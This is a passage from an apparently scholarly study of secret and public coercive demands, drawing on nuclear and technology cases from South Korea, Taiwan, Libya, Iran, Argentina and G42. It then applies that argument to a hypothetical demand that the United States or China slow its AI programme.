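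Other events could account for much of the pattern. After the war of October 1973, fewer Soviet Jews may have wanted to move to Israel. Congress also capped government-backed credit to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years, which made compliance less rewarding. In the late 1970s Moscow wanted SALT II and hoped for better trade terms, and after the invasion of Afghanistan it had little prospect of either.

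The events of late 1974 are more direct evidence about saving face. In October, Jackson announced at the White House that he had reached an understanding with the administration, and said he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year. Gromyko had already been discussing emigration privately with Kissinger. Eight days after the announcement, he gave Kissinger a letter denying that Moscow had made any such promise. Kissinger did not tell Congress about the letter. TASS published it in December, shortly before the final vote, and in January Moscow rejected the trade agreement.

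This sequence closely fits the argument for secrecy. The Soviets had been letting people leave in large numbers without admitting to responding to American pressure, and they objected when Jackson presented the emigration as something he had won from them. But Congress had passed the limit on credit in the same weeks, so Moscow also had an economic reason to back out. The letter is good evidence that Jackson's publicity angered the Soviet leadership, but weaker evidence that it reduced emigration.

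### What leaders noticed

These cases mostly concern the target's fear of looking weak. The argument for public demands relies instead on the target noticing the coercer's audience costs. In 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that this mechanism had decided any of them. Slantchev, in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, summarises Trachtenberg's three claims: democratic leaders avoid committing themselves in public, their opponents take no notice when they do, and other factors explain the outcomes better.

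Snyder and Borghard reached similar conclusions, and their cases show what leaders paid attention to instead. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France publicly threatened to use force against Egypt. Nasser watched film of a huge anti-war rally in London and cancelled his plans to go into hiding. He was interested in British politics, but he saw a divided country rather than a prime minister committed by his own public threat. Khrushchev expected Kennedy to keep quiet about any missiles in Cuba until after the 1962 congressional elections. According to one of Khrushchev's assistants, nobody in Moscow realised that publicising the demand about Turkey would make things harder for the White House.

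Suez also included a threat that worked without audience costs. Washington threatened to block British access to dollars while the pound was in trouble, and Britain quickly accepted a ceasefire. The threat worked because Britain needed the money, and no American president had to stake his reputation on it in front of voters. However, Washington had opposed the invasion publicly, and the Soviet Union was threatening London with missiles at the same time. The ceasefire was also not especially humiliating at home, since 53 percent of the British public thought it was right to accept it.

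Carter's threats during the Iran hostage crisis differed both in how public they were and in what they demanded. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, he warned Iran, partly in private, of grave consequences if it harmed the hostages or put them on trial. Iran did neither. In April 1980 he publicly threatened military action unless Iran released them, and it refused. The first threat was meant to deter Iran from acting, and the second to compel it to act. Snyder and Borghard conclude that the outcomes differed because of what Carter demanded, not because of the publicity.

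Slantchev thinks that Trachtenberg's evidence often supports the theory he is attacking. If leaders avoid public commitments because they fear being unable to back down later, they must believe that such commitments make backing down harder. Some of the same crises also show that a retreat can do political damage at home, even when the government does not answer to voters as a democracy does. In 1878 Russia gave way to Britain and other powers over its gains from a war with Turkey. Russians blamed their ambassador in London, Pyotr Shuvalov, for the humiliation, which ruined his career. In 1911 the German government stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco and then suffered heavy political damage for accepting a settlement that Germans saw as a defeat.

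Slantchev's most useful disagreement with Snyder and Borghard is about the border dispute between India and China. India discovered a Chinese road in disputed territory in 1958 and privately demanded that China withdraw. In September 1959 Prime Minister Nehru published the correspondence, and Indians were furious. The two countries went to war in 1962. Slantchev believes the governments might have settled the dispute in private but could not settle it once the public knew. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up the territory.

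Snyder and Borghard reply that Nehru wanted a hard line from the start. He ordered troops forward at the end of 1960, when public interest in the border had died down, and he wrongly believed that India would win any fight. On their reading, secrecy would not have produced a compromise because Nehru did not want one. The private stage had not brought the two sides together, which supports this reading. But Nehru's remark suggests that publicity would have made a compromise harder if he had changed his mind.

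Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of the doubts about audience costs but argue that histories of individual crises are a much weaker way to detect them than Trachtenberg and others believe. Humiliation is hard to detect in such histories too. A leader who refuses a demand because he fears looking weak has good reason to tell his colleagues that he is defending a principle, as Castro did, and the minutes will then record that explanation instead of his fear.

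## Weapons and technology programmes given up under foreign pressure

A government can often stop a technical programme less visibly than it can withdraw troops or give up land. Outsiders rarely see what happens inside a laboratory, and the programme usually has a civilian side that the government can keep. For the same reasons, the government can quietly restart the programme later.

### South Korea's French plant

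In the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began a secret project to build nuclear weapons. The United States had decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops, and Park doubted that the rest would stay. To get plutonium for a bomb, his government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would extract it from used reactor fuel. Officially the plant was for study and training.

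Park did not guard the secret closely. According to an American intelligence report in Burr's (2017) *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, he told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. But his officials defended the French plant as a modest laboratory, not a national achievement, and a May 1975 decree let the police punish anyone who criticised his government.

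That August, US Ambassador Richard Sneider privately asked ministers to cancel the plant and warned that they were risking an American loan for South Korea's second nuclear power reactor. *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76* (Choi, 2013) reports that Sneider never mentioned nuclear weapons when he raised the matter with Park's chief secretary. He asked only for an end to the talks with France, so Park could comply without admitting that he had wanted a bomb.

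The Americans' visits also had cover stories. When Defense Secretary James Schlesinger came to Seoul in August, the newspapers reported a routine security meeting, but he told Park that breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which South Korea had ratified in April, would destroy the alliance.

This discretion did not work at first. South Korea's acting foreign minister refused in September and again in October. South Korean officials said that cancelling would mean a serious loss of face, but they seem to have worried mainly about losing face with France, which was bound to know if they broke the contract. They also resented that Washington had let Japan buy a much larger plant. Keeping the demand out of the Korean newspapers addressed neither complaint.

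In November two of Kissinger's advisers, Philip Habib and Winston Lord, told him that there was "an element of bluff" in Seoul's position and recommended more pressure. Their fallback was a moratorium on the plant, which would give Park a "face-saving way" to back down. The dispute reached the press the same month, and Japan asked Washington for an explanation. Kissinger chose pressure, and on December 9 Habib met Park in secret. The record of their conversation is still closed, but Choi thinks Habib may have threatened sanctions. Seoul soon said it would review the contract.

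The press leak came before this change of position and didn't prevent it. The leak may not have made it much harder for Park to back down, since he controlled what most Koreans could read, and foreign reports of American concern were less embarrassing than the text of an ultimatum.

Washington and its allies also offered rewards. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), Seoul asked in December for "concrete information" about the nuclear help it would get if it cancelled. In a telegram, the State Department left room for a "face-saving quid" but asked for South Korea's assurance first. Canada refused to sell its reactors unless Seoul gave up the plant, and signed an agreement in January 1976. France had said it would not object to cancellation if its company recovered its costs.

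Accounts differ on when Park gave in, partly because he drew out the process. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* describes a group of scholars who think he was always willing to trade the programme away and delayed to get better terms. The paper itself places the official decision in January 1976, but Choi finds that Seoul did not cancel the contract until shortly before mid-September. By then Washington had threatened to review its support for South Korea. It had also joined Park in a show of force after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at the border, which gave him some evidence that the Americans would stay.

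South Korea never got the French plant, but its suspension of the wider weapons programme was less secure. According to a CIA report discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park suspended the whole programme in December 1976, though some activity continued. He tried to revive it when President Carter set out to withdraw American troops. Han (2020), in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, dates the closure of the weapons and missile institutes to 1982, under a later president. Yoon (2008), in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*, reported that South Korea's foreign ministry had opened its papers on the affair after keeping them closed for 30 years.

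### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan's foreign minister assured American visitors in 1973 that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea of buying a reprocessing plant. American officials returned with new demands in 1976, 1977, 1978 and 1988.

In late August 1976, before the United States made its private demand, the *Washington Post* reported that Taiwan seemed to be reprocessing nuclear fuel. Ambassador Leonard Unger then delivered a written protest, and within three weeks of the article Premier Chiang Ching-kuo's cabinet had publicly renounced both nuclear weapons and reprocessing. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, notes that an authoritarian government could make such decisions without regard to public opinion. However, Taiwan continued the work it had renounced, according to the Taipei Times (1999).

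In early 1977 inspectors found an unmonitored exit from the used-fuel pool of Taiwan's research reactor. The Carter administration responded with far larger demands. Taiwan was to shut down the reactor, hand over its plutonium and end all work that could produce material for weapons. The State Department drafted the reply it wanted from Chiang, according to Carnegie Endowment (2007). He accepted the main demands in April.

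Taiwan's own nuclear scientists were told that the reactor had closed for routine maintenance. Only a few officials at the institute knew this was untrue. In May, Victor Cheng of Taiwan's atomic energy commission went to Washington wanting to restart the reactor. One concern was that the staff, who knew how long maintenance takes, would grow suspicious if it went on too long. The cover story had begun to lose credibility within weeks.

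Washington also asked Chiang to change what he said in public. He had claimed that Taiwan could make nuclear weapons but did not intend to. After Unger raised this in March 1977, Chiang agreed that there was no need to say more about it. Whatever Washington's reason for asking, his agreement made it harder for Chiang to turn the hidden work into a source of national pride.

Chiang took offence even though these exchanges were private. When Unger brought another protest in September 1978, over signs of secret uranium enrichment, Chiang said the Americans "should take the President's word". He complained that they treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Unger had never seen him so annoyed. Chiang still gave the assurance within a week.

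The last confrontation began in January 1988, when the United States brought Colonel Chang Hsien-yi and his family out of Taiwan. Chang, the deputy director of the nuclear institute, had been passing information to the CIA. The Americans feared that Taiwan would identify and prosecute him, embarrassing both governments, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). American inspectors then found a new laboratory for handling radioactive fuel. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory and permanently close the research reactor. Taiwan also surrendered the heavy water that the reactor needed to run.

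The story reached the newspapers in March, when the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant under American pressure and had repeatedly denied planning to make weapons. The 1988 concession has lasted, unlike the earlier ones. The greater publicity may have helped, but so did the loss of the equipment and the knowledge that the CIA had recruited one of the programme's senior managers. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* also credits the earlier American restrictions with making it possible to stop the revived work.

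### Libya's announcement of a free choice

Libya also hid its nuclear programme. In January 2003 its foreign minister dismissed talk of such a programme as "CIA propaganda", but Pauly estimates that Libya had recently paid the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan $100 million to $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

The pressure on Libya was partly public. The United States had imposed sanctions for decades, and its invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was a warning to any government it suspected of building weapons of mass destruction. But the two sides bargained in secret. In earlier private talks, American diplomats had told the Libyans that Washington would lift its own sanctions only if they gave up their nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In 2003 President Bush gave the negotiations to the CIA, which worked with British intelligence.

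Much of the secrecy protected the talks with Libya from people on the coercers' side rather than from Libyan public opinion. The families of Americans killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for which Libya was responsible, had become a powerful lobby against any deal. British officials wanted to keep out John Bolton, a senior American official who opposed compromise. Israel, which might have bombed the Libyan sites, was not told either.

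Secrecy also made the coercers' promise of restraint easier to believe. In October 2003 they seized centrifuge parts from a ship on its way to Libya. Bolton wanted to announce the seizure, but the White House kept it quiet, and intelligence officers told the Libyans privately four days later. Libya let inspectors in within two weeks. Muammar Qaddafi's son later said that the secrecy had persuaded his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack.

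The concession itself was public. The Americans and British wanted Libya to admit to the programmes and say it would eliminate them. In a telephone call in the last days of the talks, Qaddafi told Prime Minister Tony Blair that he did not want to appear to have given in to Washington and that he feared an attack if he confessed. On December 19 his foreign minister announced that Libya had decided "with its own free will" to give up its banned weapons. Qaddafi endorsed this in a single written sentence. The same day, Bush said publicly that American actions had sent a message to other governments seeking such weapons.

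Qaddafi's request is direct evidence that he cared about looking weak, though we know of it through an American official's account. Even so, he accepted a version of events that few foreigners can have believed. The book's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, argues that he worried less about a reputation for yielding than about what his coercers would do once he had confessed. Libya's behaviour supports this. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein five days before the announcement, Libya hesitated and again asked for assurances that Washington did not want to overthrow Qaddafi.

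Libya kept its side of the bargain, and by September 2004 it had shipped out everything it had bought from Khan. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and later restored full diplomatic relations. But in 2011 it joined the military intervention that helped Libyan rebels overthrow Qaddafi. Participants' accounts of the White House debate suggest that hardly anyone mentioned the 2003 bargain except a few younger officials, who worried about the lesson Iran might draw.

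### The part of Iran's programme that nobody had celebrated

Iran is the most useful case for comparing secret work with publicly celebrated work, because one government did both. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. A year later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, gave Iran a public deadline to explain its activities. In October 2003 Iran told three European foreign ministers that it would suspend enrichment, and described the suspension as voluntary and temporary.

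Iran also had a secret project to design a warhead. Documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 show that in 2003 officials split the project into work that scientists could do openly, because it had a plausible civilian use, and work that had to stay hidden. The IAEA later concluded that Iran's coordinated weapons effort had stopped by the end of 2003, though it found signs of some further activity up to 2009.

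Iran's leaders could end this hidden project without a public explanation, but they could not do the same with enrichment. After the suspension collapsed in 2005 and 2006, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad made enrichment a national cause. Iran created a National Nuclear Technology Day and put an atomic symbol on a banknote.

The two kinds of work also differed in value, which weakens what looks like good evidence that pride makes a programme harder to stop. Enrichment gave Iran fuel for reactors and most of what it would need for a bomb, while warhead design could wait until there was material to put in a warhead. Iran gave up the part it could most easily resume. No secret ultimatum about the warhead project has come to light, so the episode is an example of a hidden concession made under largely public pressure.

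Iran accepted limits on enrichment once its coercers stopped demanding that it end enrichment entirely. In 2013 American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman, and Washington accepted that Iran could keep a small enrichment programme. The public agreement of 2015 capped the programme and opened it to inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* attributes the deal partly to the Obama administration's decision to separate the nuclear dispute from its complaints about Iranian missiles and foreign policy. Iranian leaders could tell their public that the world had recognised their right to enrich. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned its limits.

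In March 2025 Trump sent Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a letter proposing talks, and then described it on television. In April his envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran might keep enriching uranium at a low level, but the next day he said publicly that Iran must stop enrichment completely. The negotiators met in private, but Iranians could easily learn what the Americans wanted, and Khamenei publicly rejected the demand. Israel attacked Iran in June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including Natanz.

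A month later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told an American interviewer that the damage had stopped enrichment, but that Iran could not give it up because it was an achievement of its own scientists and a matter of national pride. He had a bargaining reason to say so, but Iran had by then suffered heavily for refusing. War returned in 2026, and the public ultimatum that April produced a temporary truce but no Iranian announcement that enrichment was over.

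The public demands of 2025 and 2026 were also much larger than the one Iran had accepted in 2015, and they came from a government that had already withdrawn from one agreement. A secret demand for zero enrichment might have failed for the same reasons.

### Argentina's missile

Argentina shows that a government can give up a prestigious programme publicly. After Britain defeated Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982, the Argentine air force worked on the Condor II, a ballistic missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres. Egypt and Iraq took part, and European companies supplied technology. The programme began secretly, but by the late 1980s foreign newspapers were reporting on it, and its Argentine supporters presented it as proof that the country could master advanced rocketry.

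The United States feared that the missile would end up in the Middle East. American diplomats pressed President Carlos Menem's government in private, but Washington's opposition was publicly known. Menem had taken office in 1989 during an economic collapse. He wanted foreign credit, investment and close relations with Washington, and the missile stood in the way of all three.

In May 1991 Menem's government announced that it would end Argentina's missile programme. At the same time it created a civilian space agency and gave it the missile's facilities, so the government could say that Argentina was still going into space. In 1993 it shipped missile parts to Spain, and they were then sent to the United States to be destroyed. Opposition politicians and air force officers protested that Menem had humiliated the country and surrendered its sovereignty. The programme ended despite the protests,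 and Menem won re-election in 1995.

People complained about the humiliation, but it was too small to outweigh what Argentina hoped to gain. Menem also had an advantage over Iran's leaders, because he had not championed the missile himself. He had inherited it from earlier governments and from an air force that many civilians distrusted after years of military rule. A new leader can blame a programme on his predecessor unless he has built his own reputation on it.

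### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

The nearest case in artificial intelligence is G42, an Abu Dhabi company that leads much of the AI work of the United Arab Emirates. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The Emirates had made AI a national ambition and appointed a minister for it in 2017. G42 used equipment from Huawei and held investments in other Chinese technology firms, and American officials worried that advanced American technology would reach China through the company.

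During 2023 senior American officials raised these worries privately with Sheikh Tahnoon. What they said, and the intelligence behind it, was secret, but the general American position soon became public. In October Washington extended its licensing rules for advanced AI chips to more countries, including the Emirates, and in November the press reported the private pressure on G42. In December the company's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said publicly that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee on China publicly asked for an investigation of G42, and in February it emerged that the company's investment arm had sold its Chinese holdings.

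The reward was large. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and a seat on its board, under a security agreement that the US and UAE governments supported. In May 2025 the two countries announced plans for a huge AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the US government approved sales of advanced chips to G42.

No published record shows a secret ultimatum with a deadline and a threatened punishment, so G42 is at best a partial example of a secret demand. Peng was also unusually open about the pressure. He presented the change as a business decision but did not hide that American suppliers had made him choose. He could say so because the demand did not threaten the programme that the Emirates were proud of. Giving up Chinese suppliers brought more computing power and a famous partner, whereas South Korea and Taiwan had to give up what their scientists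 were trying to build.

It is harder to say how complete the break was, because another Abu Dhabi investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly took over management of G42's China-focused fund. Outsiders can check whether a company has replaced its Huawei equipment more easily than whether its backers have lost interest in China.

### Secrecy or dependence?

| Disputed work | What the public knew of the work | How the target learned of the demand | Dependence on the coercer | Result |
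|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's reprocessing plant | A little | In private, with a leak | Very high | Cancelled |
| Taiwan's plutonium work, 1976–78 | Very little | In private, with a leak in 1976 | Very high | Promises, then more secret work |
| Taiwan's plutonium work, 1988 | Very little | In private | Very high | Shut down |
| Libya's weapons programmes | Libya denied them | Public sanctions, secret talks | Low, but sanctions hurt | Dismantled |
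| Iran's warhead project, 2003 | Nothing official | Public pressure on related work | Low | Mostly halted |
| Iran's enrichment, 2025–26 | A great deal | In public, with private talks | Low | Refused |
| Argentina's Condor II | A good deal | In private and in public | High | Destroyed |
| G42's Chinese ties | Some | In private, then in public | High | Largely cut |

Dependence explains the South Korean and Taiwanese concessions at least as well as secrecy does. Both governments relied on the United States for protection from a hostile neighbour and needed its help for their nuclear power stations. As in the earlier worked example, secrecy makes no difference once the threatened damage is large enough, and a government that might lose its main ally probably faces damage that large.

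Taiwan renounced reprocessing within weeks of the *Washington Post* article, South Korea changed course within about two months of its own leak, and G42 announced its break with Chinese suppliers soon after the press described the American pressure. This is rough evidence that South Korea and Taiwan did not need secrecy to yield, since publicity should otherwise have made them more stubborn. But the authorities in all these places had considerable control over the domestic news, and the same leaks might have done more harm in a country with a free press and an election coming.

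The targets' dependence on the United States strengthened Washington's threats and also let it send its own inspectors into Taiwan's laboratories, an influence Burr says it lacked over India and Pakistan. Washington could also supply a substitute for what it asked them to give up. Choi notes that the United States already kept about 600 nuclear weapons in South Korea, so a credible promise to stay was worth more to Park than the few bombs he might have built. G42 similarly received American chips and money in place of Chinese equipment.

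But dependence did not make these governments keep their promises. Taiwan was as dependent as any state in the table and went back to forbidden work more than once. Depending on Washington made it dangerous to refuse its demands, but also dangerous to have no weapons of their own, so these governments had a new reason to want the bomb each time Washington came closer to abandoning them. Park revived his programme after Carter planned to withdraw troops, and Chiang knew during the disputes of 1977 and 1978 that Washington was preparing to recognise Beijing.

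Libya did not rely on American protection, so dependence also explains little about its concessions. But decades of sanctions had held back its oil industry, and Washington could offer something valuable by lifting them. Secrecy seems to have mattered more there than in Seoul or Taipei, mainly because it kept opponents of a deal out of the talks and made the American promise of restraint more believable. It is impossible to tell whether Qaddafi would have refused the same terms in public.

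### Hidden and celebrated programmes

The cases in the table fit the idea that a hidden programme is easier to stop quietly than a celebrated one. Three of the four governments with hidden weapons work dismantled or cancelled the disputed part, and the fourth, Iran, halted most of it. The clearest refusal came from the government with the most celebrated programme.

Israel is an exception because it did not back down, even though its nuclear work at Dimona was hidden and President Kennedy's ultimatum was private. It accepted stage-managed inspections and continued the work. It wanted the bomb badly enough that sparing its leaders embarrassment made little difference. Argentina is also an exception, because it gave up a missile publicly even though many of its citizens admired the weapon.

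Like the larger datasets, this short list may be missing both quiet successes and quiet failures, so the pattern could be stronger or weaker than it looks.

What the coercer asked for may matter more than whether the programme as a whole was famous. South Korea and Taiwan kept their nuclear power stations, Argentina got a space agency, and G42 kept its AI business. Iran kept some enrichment in 2015 but refused ten years later when told to give up all of it. In each of the successful cases, the leader could point to something valuable that the country still had. Smaller demands are also easier to accept for reasons unrelated to pride, so these cases don't prove that pride was the obstacle. They do suggest that a coercer facing a celebrated programme should look for a dangerous part that the public has never heard of or wouldn't miss.

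That approach makes cheating easier, because a state can use the part it keeps to hide the part it was supposed to end. Taiwan's research reactor served legitimate science and could also produce plutonium. Washington could not have learned from satellite photographs which purpose the scientists had in mind. It took repeated inspections to raise suspicions and an informant in the institute's management to bring the matter to a head. Cheung, in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, describes the programme as a closely guarded secret from the 1960s to the 1980s, through more than a decade of American demands that it stop.

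## Applying the argument to a state-backed AI programme

There is no public record of one government secretly ordering another to stop developing artificial intelligence. The Emirati company G42 dropped Chinese suppliers under American pressure, but it kept its AI business. Any judgement about whether a secret demand could slow a great power's AI programme must therefore rest on what strategists have proposed and officials have said. The United States and China are the most likely parties, and either could be the coercer or the target.

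### Why a government might make the demand

The best-known reason comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They worry about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state with sole control of it might dominate every rival, and losing control of it could endanger everyone. They expect that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before either happened, perhaps through cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, strikes on the data centres that house the project's chips. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM.

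They describe this as deterrence, and their main example is a project in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. The term is correct if the rival has not yet started the dangerous work. But a demand to stop a project that a government has already funded and announced is compellence, which Schelling thought harder because complying looks more like submission.

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss covert sabotage at length, but their account of deterrence doesn't cover whether a government should make its threat in public or in secret. They want each side's readiness to act to be "common knowledge", which two governments could achieve without telling their citizens. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja recommend a continuing dialogue in which states clarify what they would not tolerate, but they don't discuss who else should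 hear it. Nor does *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the most advanced AI development.

The critics do raise two problems that apply to any demand, secret or public. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, point out that halting an AI programme harms a state about as much as having it sabotaged, since the state loses the programme either way. In the terms used earlier, the threatened damage W would be no larger than v, the value of what the target gives up. The target would then have no reason to comply, even if it were certain the threat would be carried out and felt no humiliation.

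Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because it would push a rival to use less risky methods and spend money on protection. A coercer that wants compliance needs more than this. It could threaten something besides the project, such as trade, or ask the rival to give up only a small part of the project while threatening all of it.

The other problem concerns inspections, which Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand. MIRI calls this circular, because the state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A coercer might have to threaten assets unrelated to AI, which MIRI considers unprecedented. MIRI's essay also describes exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped.

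### How far each government has staked its standing on AI

The first premise is that leaders suffer at home when people see them give in. Both governments have done a lot to make that true of AI. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order committing the United States to "global AI dominance". In July his government published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title, and wrote in it that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). A president who slowed down after that would have to explain why he had let the other side catch up.

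China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to Quartz (2026), Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that China was the leading advocate of open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and promised training programmes for developing countries. China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations there, Asia Times (2026) reports. Chinese state media and commentators then attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the advantage.

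Both countries have a prestige programme, but they take pride in somewhat different things. American officials talk mostly about being first. Chinese officials also talk about self-sufficiency and about sharing the technology with poorer countries. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of it. If he is right, delaying the most advanced model would embarrass Beijing less than it would Washington. Closing off China's open models might embarrass Beijing more.

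Official language shows what leaders have claimed, but not whether citizens would punish them for backing down. The Chinese survey experiments on that question concerned a conflict with Japan, and most people probably care less about a training run than about disputed islands. A training run is the process, often lasting weeks or months, in which thousands of chips build a model from huge amounts of data. Few citizens know when one starts or ends, so a leader can make it a matter of national honour only by talking about it.

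Pride may also be a smaller obstacle to backing down than the value a leader places on the programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe it as driven by the belief that whoever first builds AI that matches the best humans at every mental task could use it to take control of everyone else. A leader who believes this places an enormous value on continuing. With a humiliation cost of 40 and a concession worth 20, a secret threat can work if it is more than a third as credible as a public one. If the concession were worth 200, the secret threat would have to be 83 percent as credible, and the coercer would have to threaten damage worth more than 200.

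James Fearon, whose work on audience costs began the argument for public threats, argues in an essay for Kreps and colleagues that even very advanced AI would give its owner limited power to coerce a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. A leader who agreed with Fearon would expect to lose less by slowing down, so embarrassment would make up more of his reason to refuse. Secrecy therefore helps most when the target's leader doubts his own government's claims that it is in a race for survival.

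### Who would still know about the demand

Under the second premise, keeping the demand secret removes most of the humiliation. An envoy could deliver a demand to a president and two or three advisers, but AI policy involves many more people. In an earlier round of US–China talks on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's supporting agencies included its science and industry ministries, its economic planners and its internet regulator. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side.

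Most of these officials would not need to know about a secret demand. The people who run the project probably would, and in the United States they work for private companies. Mueller notes that Washington has only limited influence over these companies, and that Chinese leaders may doubt it could control what an American laboratory built. An American president who wanted to comply would have to persuade several competing companies to slow down together, or explain to one why it should fall behind the others.

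Washington can sometimes get a developer to withdraw a model. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* says that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide, after a hacking incident linked to China. But customers everywhere could see that the models had gone, and newspapers reported the government's role. A foreign demand behind such a withdrawal might have stayed secret for a while, but the concession would still have been visible.

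Beijing controls its developers and the news more closely than Washington does, so it could more easily keep the secret from its citizens. But a Chinese leader, like other autocrats, may have more to fear from the insiders who know.

### Whether the target would believe the threat

The third premise fits the US–China rivalry better than most of the historical cases in one respect. Trager's explanation of why private threats can be believed requires a target dangerous enough that a bluffer risks provoking it. The United States and China can each do the other great harm, so each has a reason not to threaten lightly.

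The content of the threat is harder to believe. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks are more plausible but would do less damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which would reduce the damage further. A secret demand also gives the target time to copy its work elsewhere and protect its data centres, much as a warning to Iraq would have given it time to defend Osirak.

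Mueller points out that a government can hope to escape retaliation for a covert attack because the victim may not be able to prove who did it. This suits a state that only wants to damage a project. Hendrycks and Khoja say for this reason that their scheme doesn't depend on the victim identifying the attacker. But a coercer that wants obedience needs the target to know who attacked it. Training runs often fail by themselves, and a target that blames a failure on its own software learns nothing about anyone's resolve. The coercer can privately tell the target that it was responsible without revealing this to the world.

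Economic threats would be easier to believe, since both governments have carried them out. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. But a punishment already in force can't be threatened again. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators expect Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI in any case. If China's leaders think so too, they have the same reason to refuse as Saddam Hussein, who expected sanctions whether or not he let inspectors in.

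The coercer's promise of restraint would also have to cover its own AI programme. A target that slows down while the coercer speeds up will be weaker when the next demand arrives. Mueller warns that racing hard makes reassurance more difficult, because foreign governments judge a state by its actions when its actions and words conflict. A target would find it hard to accept a private assurance from a government that is publicly trying to win the race.

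### From extra tests to a cancelled project

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the coercer asks for. The concessions below are listed from easiest to hardest for the target to pass off as its own decision.

| Concession | Who would notice | Possible cover story | Could the coercer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding safety tests | Staff, then the public | Ordinary caution | Only if it sees the results |
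| Delaying an unannounced training run | Staff and some suppliers | Technical trouble | Poorly |
| Withholding a finished model | Staff, investors, competitors | Security | Yes for public release, poorly for private use |
| Capping computing power | Chip and electricity suppliers, investors | Cost or shortages | Partly, by counting chips and buildings |
| Cancelling an announced project | Everyone | New priorities | Fairly easily |

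Extra tests come first because people can see them without suspecting foreign pressure, and officials already discuss them openly. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that talks with China would cover how to assess advanced models before release. A government that introduced longer tests a few months later could say it was following good practice. But the tests might not slow the programme much, and the target state would decide whether a model had passed.

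Beijing may soon have a cover story for withholding a model. Quartz reports that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most capable models. If they adopted such a policy for their own reasons, one more unreleased model would attract little attention. But a developer can keep using a model it doesn't release, so withholding it from the public would do nothing for a coercer worried about AI systems designing their successors.

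A state can easily hide a delay to a training run only if nobody has announced the run. Once a leader has promised the world's most powerful model by a certain date, the public will notice a missed deadline. The nuclear cases suggested looking for a dangerous part of the work that the public had never heard of, and an unannounced training run fits that description well.

### An open halt and a quiet delay

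The leak formula shows how much the choice of concession could matter. Suppose the threatened damage is 100 and the threat has a credibility of 0.5, so the target's leader expects to lose 50 by refusing. If he slowed the project, he would lose 20 from the slowdown itself, another 40 if citizens saw him give in, and a further 20 if they discovered that he had hidden the deal.

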